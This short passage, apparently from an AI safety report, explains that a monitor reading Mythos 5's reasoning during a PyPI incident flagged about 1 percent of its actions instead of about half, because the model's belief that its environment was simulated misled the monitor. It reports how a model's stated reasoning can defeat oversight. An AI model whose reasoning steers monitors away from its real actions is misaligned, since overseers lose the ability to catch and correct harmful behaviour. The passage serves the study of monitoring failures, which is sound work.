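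Monitoring in deployment can help where tests fall short, but the model's stated belief can also mislead a monitor. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.
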